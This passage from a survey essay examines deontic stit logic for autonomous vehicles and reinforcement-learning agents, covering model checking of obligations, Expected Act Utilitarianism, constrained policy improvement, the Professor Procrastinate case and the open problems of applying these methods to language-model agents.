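The fourth rule is the one that applies to overtaking on a blind bend, so the encoding does not cover the part of the overtaking example where it would be most useful. It also relies on a definition of "reckless" that someone else would have to supply.

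The two versions of the first rule differ when a car cannot guarantee safety. If a collision is inevitable, the duty to prevent it no longer applies, but the duty not to see to one remains, and the car fulfils it automatically. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that this second, weaker duty is more practical over a long period, because a choice made now can rarely guarantee that no collision will ever happen. But it may demand very little. If we apply it to collisions of any kind, the car in the overtaking example satisfies it whatever it does, even when it overtakes on h2 and the cars crash, because none of its choices guarantees a collision.

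The third rule causes more trouble. In a first attempt, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas require each car to see to it that *either it does not proceed or all the others have given it the right of way*. If a car slides on a wet road and is bound to proceed, only the second alternative is left, so the car ought to see to it that all the others give way. This is unreasonable because it has no control over them.

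They replace this with a duty to see to it that if the car does not have the right of way, it does not proceed. But the new version has the same logical form as the old one, since "if it does not have the right of way, it does not proceed" is true exactly when the car has the right of way or does not proceed. The sliding car therefore still acquires a duty to see to it that it has the right of way. A better repair, following the weaker form of the first rule, is to require only that the car not *deliberatively* see to it that it proceeds without the right of way. A car that will proceed whatever it chooses would satisfy this requirement.

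### Accidents between other cars

Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car can also contribute to an accident between two other cars, for instance by braking repeatedly until the car behind does the same and is hit by a third. They count contributing to such an accident as deliberatively seeing to it. On their reading, RSS permits a car to refrain from refraining from seeing to such an accident. Since refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, RSS so read permits a car to see to accidents between others.

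This unwelcome conclusion does not quite fit the example. A car that brakes does not guarantee a crash, because the drivers behind can still choose how closely to follow and how hard to brake, so by the stit definition it does not see to the crash. The derivation covers only the rarer and worse case in which a car's choice makes an accident between others certain. Lorini and Sartor's account of influence may suit the braking car better, since it lets the influenced drivers keep their other options.

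### Checking a motorway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the model checker on a stit automaton they built from Alain Girault's 2004 controller for entering, cruising on and leaving a motorway. Since other cars may drive recklessly, a collision can follow from every state except the one in which the car has abandoned its attempt to enter.

The automaton has futures in which the car enters the motorway, reaches the exit within four steps and never collides. But the car has no duty to see to it that there is never a collision, because it cannot guarantee this alone. It seems paradoxical that the car still has no such duty under the condition that no collision ever happens. This is because the condition only limits which histories the algorithm compares. For the duty to hold, the best actions must still guarantee safety on all their histories, including those that violate the condition.

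Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then modified the automaton. They gave the car the option of not yielding and made a collision possible only if it takes this option and another driver is aggressive. They tried two sets of weights for the modified version. The results for the state in which the car is passing a motorway entry are:

| Obligation or permission | Original automaton | Modified, yielding is best | Modified, not yielding is also optimal |
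|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| The car may choose not to hold back until others give way | Yes | No | Yes |
| The car may deliberately ensure that it does not hold back | No | No | Yes |

The permission in the first column of results means very little, because in the original automaton the car always holds back from this state onwards. It therefore never *deliberatively* holds back, and it satisfies the formula trivially. Anyone who saw only "yes" might think the controller could drive assertively.

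The car has the same options in the last two columns, but changing the weights reverses all three verdicts. With another choice of weights that favours careful driving, the car is also no longer permitted to leave the motorway early, which would matter if it were an ambulance. The checker can reveal such side effects so that a designer can change the weights, but it can't determine which weights are right.

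A successful check shows only that the weights give the car a certain obligation, not that the car will behave well. A controller might still violate the obligation. If the controller always makes an optimal choice, it fulfils every obligation that the weights generate, including any that result from a mistake in the weights.

### Proofs about time

The language of Lyon and van Berkel's procedure can't refer to the future, so it can't express a duty to hold back *until* another driver gives way. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines obligations with operators for "at the next moment" and "until". An interpreted system is a set of histories, each divided into numbered stages. It specifies which histories are the same up to a given stage, which of them contain the same action by an agent, and which of each agent's actions are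 allowed. Each agent always has at least one allowed action, and ought to see to it that A if every one of its allowed actions guarantees A.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all interpreted systems, and that the logic is decidable. Under one axiom, whatever all the agents together guarantee about the next moment is settled once that moment arrives. This expresses the rule that agents cannot choose between undivided histories.

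They are interested in the logic partly because it can help to analyse legal relations, such as the power to change what people owe each other. Someone who has received an offer to buy a phone can accept it, and so see to it that one party ought to pay and the other ought to hand over the phone. Right of way fits the same pattern, since an oncoming driver may be able to see to it that, at the next moment, the car is permitted to proceed.

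The logic can be used to prove general facts about systems that a model checker examines one at a time. The runs of a stit automaton are also sequences of stages, and its optimal actions can be treated as the allowed ones. Anything provable in the logic therefore holds for the automaton.

A formula that is not provable may still hold for every automaton, because an interpreted system can leave out histories that an automaton would include. For example, an interpreted system can describe a car that can wait a little longer at every stage but doesn't wait forever on any history. An automaton that lets the car wait at every stage also has a run on which the car waits forever.

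The problem is decidable, but solving it may still be impractical. For a similar temporal stit logic without an operator for all agents acting together, the problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

### What the model leaves out

Neither proof nor model checking can detect that somebody has left the oncoming car out of the description. Without that car, overtaking is worth 10 and waiting 7, so the model checker would correctly report an obligation to overtake. A proof from the premise that the lane is empty could reach the same conclusion. Neither program would flag an error if somebody raised the value of a safe pass or lowered the value of waiting, since both would accept the new numbers or the duties derived from them.

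Girault proved that there would be no collisions if every car used his controller. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas dropped that assumption and found that a collision was possible from almost every state. Both results are correct for their models, but only the second applies to a motorway shared with human drivers.

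## Obligations for agents that learn from reward

The designer of a stit automaton decides how good each step is, and somebody else may write the controller. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns its own controller. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can.

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (situations the system can be in), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. A policy assigns an action to every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from every starting state.

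An engineer can see from the numbers what a machine will do in a small Markov decision process, but not in a large one, where the machine may have learned norms that nobody intended. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), which is meant to state those norms in a form that the engineer can read and check.

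### From a decision process to a tree

Suppose the road is clear with probability 0.8. The car starts in the state "behind a slow vehicle", and the usual values serve as rewards for the states that its actions lead to. The MDP becomes a stit model as follows:

1. The starting state becomes the first moment.
2. Every visit to a state becomes a moment of its own. If waiting leaves the car behind the same vehicle, the MDP has one state with an arrow looping back to it, while the tree has a new moment for each visit.
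3. As with a stit automaton, runs become histories, here valued by the discounted sum of their rewards, and the actions available at a visit become choices.
4. The transition probabilities become the probabilities of the branches.

If there is no reward after the first step, and discounting starts only after that step, overtaking has a value of 8, waiting 7 and reversing 4.6. The oncoming driver is no longer an agent in this model. Her choice is now included in the probabilities of each action's outcomes, so Horty's doubts about assigning probabilities to other people's choices apply to any MDP of traffic.

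When further choices follow, the worth of a choice K depends on them too. For each moment m′ that K can lead to next, EAU adds the reward there to the discounted worth of the best choice K′ available there, and then averages over the moments:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × [R(m′) + γ × max Q(K′)].

Reinforcement learning defines the optimal action in a Markov decision process (MDP) by the Bellman equation, which also defines the optimal choice in the tree. Both calculations use the same rewards and probabilities, so a choice is optimal in the tree exactly when the corresponding action is optimal in the MDP. This assumes that the value of a history is a discounted sum of its rewards. Stit automata also allow the value to be the lowest reward along the history, and the correspondence would not follow in that case.

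### Obligations about probabilities

As before, an agent ought to see to whatever all its optimal choices guarantee. When outcomes depend on chance, a choice can guarantee a lot about how likely an event is, even though it guarantees very little about what will happen. EAU therefore takes its statements from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas can bound the probability of a course of events. None of the car's choices guarantees a safe pass, but overtaking guarantees that the car passes safely *with probability at least 0.8*. Since overtaking is now the only optimal choice, the car ought to see to that.

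Take the requirement that, with probability at least 0.5, a robot reaches its goal and avoids a pit. In PCTL this becomes

P≥0.5(¬pit U goal),

where U means "until": with probability at least 0.5, the robot eventually reaches the goal and is not in the pit at any time before then. The corresponding obligation, for a robot α, is

⊗[α cstit: P≥0.5(¬pit U goal)],

where ⊗ marks what the robot ought to see to.

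The requirement can't be split into a probability of at least 0.5 of reaching the goal and a probability of at least 0.5 of avoiding the pit, because the robot could meet both without ever reaching the goal safely. For example, it might fall into the pit and climb out to the goal half the time, and stay clear of both the other half. The formula with "until" also allows the robot to fall into the pit after reaching the goal, which matters only if the robot keeps moving.

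*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Alena Makarova and Houssam Abbas, addresses why the threshold is 0.5 and not 0.51. It says that engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of components and a wider case for what is acceptable. That seems fair for a braking system, but it is less clear what the threshold for a duty of respect or privacy would be based on.

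To check an obligation, the 2022 program first finds the optimal actions. For each one, it builds a model in which only that action is available at the start, then uses PRISM, an existing probabilistic model checker, to test the PCTL formula on that model. The agent has the obligation if every test succeeds.

This works only if somebody knows which obligation to ask about. Listing every obligation is impractical, because even a low limit on length can leave more than 100,000 formulas, and most obligations are trivial. For example, one obligation that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated at random concerned the probability that the agent would stay in a particular square until it fell off a cliff, but the square was a wall that the agent could never enter. They built a tool that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. The designer scores ten random obligations from 0 to 100, and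 the tool then proposes twenty more, one at a time, learning from each score.

In a pilot study with four graduate students, the obligations that the trained tool proposed scored 66 on average, against 13 for random ones. The tool had proposed an average of 95 per cent of the obligations in each student's top quarter. The study is tiny, and its grid world has no ethical content, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge. They also report that the tool can focus on one feature that the user likes and neglect others, which is worrying because the tool is meant to find surprising obligations.

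### Professor Procrastinate

The formula for Q(K) assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later moment. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known case in 1986 that shows how much depends on this assumption. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone else will write a less good one. If he accepts, however, he will in fact never write it, and the book will go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0.

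By the formula, accepting is worth 10, because the best later choice is to write. So he ought to accept, even though accepting will lead to the worst outcome. Philosophers call this view possibilism, which judges an option by what the agent could do afterwards. Actualism judges it by what the agent would do, so accepting is worth 0 and he ought to decline.

The 2022 version of EAU fixes only the agent's first action, so a lower bound on a probability must hold whatever the agent does later. The professor can accept and then not write, so accepting does not guarantee a review. He ought to accept, but at that moment he has no duty to see to it that he writes anything. Accepting is valuable because of the later choice to write, which the obligation does not cover.

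Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2024 paper, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removes this mismatch with a strategic stit operator, which concerns whole policies instead of single choices. An agent has an obligation if the required statement is true when the agent follows the optimal policy from now on. The professor's optimal policy is to accept and then write, so he ought to see to it that he does both. The paper also gives a method for checking whether an agent has such an obligation, and another for changing an existing policy until it meets one. The second method applies to the drone that should keep away from a playground.

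The strategic operator makes the professor's duties consistent, but he still ought to accept. Many people think that he ought to accept and write, but also that he ought not to accept. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019) explains that standard accounts cannot allow both judgments, because if he accepts and writes in all the best worlds, he accepts in all of them. EAU has the same feature, because a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each. The linguist Daniel Lassiter gave up that inference in 2011. Kai von Fintel, also a linguist, wanted to keep it, and argued that "he ought not to accept" sounds true because the story leads us to stop treating the writing as possible.

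Von Fintel's diagnosis fits EAU well. A modeller who thinks the professor's later conduct is predictable can treat it as chance instead of choice. If he would write with probability q, accepting is worth 10q, so he ought to accept only if q is above 0.5. His later conduct then has the same role in the model as the oncoming driver's. The two judgements belong to different models, and the logic doesn't have to allow both in one model.

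White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents are responsible for managing themselves, and so must consider how they are likely to go wrong. The main objection is that people who reason this way treat their own free conduct as something outside their control, and so evade responsibility for it.

The objection has less force for a machine whose engineers are responsible for what it does. While they are still designing the policy, they can choose any of its later actions, so it is reasonable to assume the best one. After training ends, that assumption may no longer be reasonable. Suppose a car is good at pulling out of its lane but often fails to return. Under EAU it may have a duty to pull out, because a better car would return in time. Anyone deciding whether this car should pull out needs to know the value that its actual policy would achieve.

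### Improving a policy under a constraint

Reinforcement learning already has a use for that second value. A standard method called policy improvement starts with some policy, asks of each action what it would be worth if the agent took it now and followed the *current* policy afterwards, and switches to a better action where there is one. Makarova and Abbas adapted this method in 2025 to find the policy that earns the most among those that satisfy a PCTL constraint. Their algorithm handles constraints of the form "with probability at least λ, A until B":

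1. Find a policy that satisfies the constraint, by maximising the probability of "A until B".
2. Go to a state and calculate, for each action there, the probability of "A until B" if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below λ. If "A until B" can no longer come true from that state, keep them all.
4. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest value.
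5. Switch to it if this is an improvement, and go on to the next state.
6. Stop when a full round of the states brings no change.

The algorithm provably ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change in a single state would improve. It must stop because every switch raises the value and there are finitely many policies. But the result is only a local optimum, since a policy that differs in several states might be much better.

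The algorithm was tested on two small MDPs, one with four states and one with six, in which a robot moves about a grid. In each case, the best policy was found by trying every policy.

| MDP | Constraint | Best possible value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Reach s3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | Best policy found |
| Four states | Reach s2 without passing s3, with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | Best policy found |
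| Six states | Reach s2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | Stuck at 26.03 |
| Six states | Reach a goal without passing a hazard, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | Stuck at a local optimum |

The third test shows how the algorithm gets stuck. Its starting policy differed from an optimal policy in a single state. Going south from s1 sometimes takes the robot to s4, where it should turn west, towards a state with a reward of 20. The starting policy instead turned east at s4 and moved back and forth without reward. This gave going south a low value, so the algorithm changed the good decision at s1 before it reached the bad one at s4. As in the professor's problem, the method rejects a first step that would be excellent if the agent then acted well, because it assumes that the agent will act badly.

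The algorithm then failed to correct the turn at s4, probably because of step 3. The constraint applies to the robot's chance of reaching s2 from the *start*, which is 0.5 under the best policy, well above the 0.3 threshold. Step 3 applies the threshold in every state from which s2 is still reachable. Turning west at s4 makes s2 unreachable, so step 3 excludes that turn, although the constraint allows it.

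Step 3, as printed, is also too lenient. Suppose a hospital robot at a junction must reach its patient with probability at least 0.3. It can go straight there, which always succeeds, or try a side door. With probability 0.6 the side door leads to a charging station, where the robot stays for good and earns a high reward. With probability 0.4 the door is stuck and the robot returns to the junction. If the current policy is to go straight to the patient, trying the door once and then following that policy reaches the patient with probability 0.4, so the action passes the test. But after the algorithm switches to the side door, the robot tries it every time it is at the junction and never reaches the patient. Going straight to the patient would now lower the reward, so the algorithm does not switch back.

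The proof that every policy along the way satisfies the constraint doesn't account for such loops. A simple fix is to recalculate the probability under the changed policy before accepting it. Makarova and Abbas list a check of the final policy among their evaluation criteria, so the gap may not have affected their results.

To escape local optima, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm pick a random permitted action with probability ε and accept it even if it lowers the value. In one successful run on the fourth test, the value fell from 149.71 to 149.53 before rising to 168.42. They ran the algorithm 100 times for each setting of ε, and on that test the best setting, 0.4, found the best policy in only 42 runs. Given unlimited time, the algorithm will find the best policy with probability 1, but they concede that this is little more than brute force. Each problem took less than a fifth of a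 second on a laptop, but these times are little guide to larger problems, because the algorithm has to revisit every state even to confirm that it has finished.

### Meeting every duty by definition

A controller that always chooses optimally fulfils every obligation derived from its weights, and an agent that maximises its reward likewise fulfils every obligation derived from that reward. If someone raises the reward for a safe pass from 10 to 20, overtaking is the best choice whenever the probability that the road is clear is above 0.35. If the probability is 0.4, the car has a duty to overtake and does so, and a checker reports that it has met all its obligations.

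So the check tests the reward rather than the agent's conduct, at least once the agent has learned to maximise. This is still useful to a designer who compares the reported obligations with her own moral judgement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present their tools largely in this way, as a means of bringing out the values implicit in a utility function, and they deny that the name "utilitarianism" commits the logic to an ethical theory. But then the moral standard in the comparison is the designer's, and "ought" in the checker's output means only "would, if it pursued its reward perfectly".

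Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. If the reward represents an agent's own interests, its optimal policy shows what it prudentially ought to do, which may be what it morally ought not to do. They argue that one needs a separate moral reward function to speak of moral duties. They criticise a project that taught the arcade character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, because the rewards behind its supposedly ethical policy mixed penalties for eating ghosts with credit for playing well.

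Makarova and Abbas separate reward from duty. In their example, a home care robot's mission is to remind someone to take her medication, help her in and out of the shower and make breakfast, all as quickly as possible. Under the 2022 approach, that reward would give the robot a duty to hurry her. In the 2025 approach, the reward covers only the mission, and a separate constraint covers such things as the order of breakfast and shower. The robot can now earn a very high reward and still breach the constraint, so checking whether it meets its duties is no longer trivial.

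In stit logic an obligation comes from values, so Makarova and Abbas suppose that a second, hidden reward lies behind the constraint. A policy satisfies the constraint if it is optimal for the hidden reward, and the algorithm looks among such policies for the one that earns the most mission reward. Makarova and Abbas never construct the hidden reward. Other researchers have proved that step-by-step rewards cannot capture some goals written in a related temporal logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. The hidden values would then have to attach to whole histories, and one would need a logical criterion to decide which histories deserve high values, but the values were supposed to supply that criterion. They admit that this circularity seems to make the hidden reward unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea in stit that obligations come from values.

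Another problem with the supposition is that an agent can fulfil an obligation without choosing optimally. In the overtaking example with a probability of 0.8, overtaking is the only optimal choice and the car ought to see to it that it does not reverse. Waiting also fulfils that obligation, although it isn't optimal. Thresholds make this problem worse. If three policies reach the goal safely with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the last two meet a threshold of 0.5. A hidden reward that depends only on whether the robot gets there safely would make either the policy with the highest probability optimal, or the one with the lowest, or all three, so it could not make exactly those two optimal.

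The separation seems right, and it does not depend on the hidden reward. A designer can impose a constraint because she has moral reasons for it, just as van Berkel and Lyon's modeller specifies ideal worlds without assigning them values. But the stit part of the logic then contributes very little. The algorithm uses only the PCTL formula, and Makarova and Abbas say that their main theorem and its proof do not use the purely stit machinery.

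### Norms from other sources

Other researchers take norms from outside the reward without using EAU. Scheutz and Little have an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in a state. The agent must then take the obligatory ones, so it has much less to explore. This avoids the circularity, but the quality of the duties depends on the experts.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) enforce explicit norms through the reward. They define violations of each norm in temporal logic, and the agent loses points whenever it commits one. They penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance because a norm counts as satisfied even when it does not apply, so an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong its task to collect more reward. Their method works with neural networks, which estimate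 values instead of storing one for every state and action, so it can handle far more states than a table could hold. They tested it on Pac-Man in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues' approach also allows norms to conflict. In EAU, an agent's obligations never conflict, and if Makarova and Abbas's constraint combined two incompatible norms, no policy would satisfy it and their algorithm could not start. With penalties, the agent can breach the less important norm and incur the penalty for it. But someone has to set the penalties, and the trade-offs are again hidden in numbers. Neufeld and colleagues search for suitable penalties by training agents and comparing the results. They avoid a strict ranking of norms because, as with rulebooks, the top norm could override everything else.

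It is too early to say which route works best. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for moral behaviour in agents that make sequences of decisions, and reports key limitations in the standard methods for safe reinforcement learning. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticises rule-based methods as a group and proposes an approach based on virtue instead.

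### Agents built on language models

The work on EAU described here deals with MDPs. None of it applies the logic to an agent built on a language model, such as one that answers emails or makes purchases. An EAU model of such an agent would need several things that nobody has yet supplied.

A modeller would first need a manageable set of states. The full state would include the whole text so far and the condition of every outside system the agent can affect, so the modeller would have to reduce it to a few facts, such as whether the user has approved a payment. A program must then determine whether those facts hold, and it is much harder to tell whether a message discloses something private than whether a robot is in a pit. The actions could be calls to outside tools instead of individual words. The model would also need estimates of how people and websites respond to each action.

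Language models usually choose their words partly at random, whereas Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. They also leave for future work the case where the agent cannot observe the full state, which is normal for an agent that deals with people by email.

To check whether an agent meets a norm that somebody has already stated, an engineer could estimate how often the agent moves between simplified states and check a PCTL formula, for example that the probability of a payment without approval is below 0.001. She would not need a reward. To derive the norm in EAU, she would also need values for the simplified states. The reward used to train a language model does not provide these, because it typically scores whole responses.
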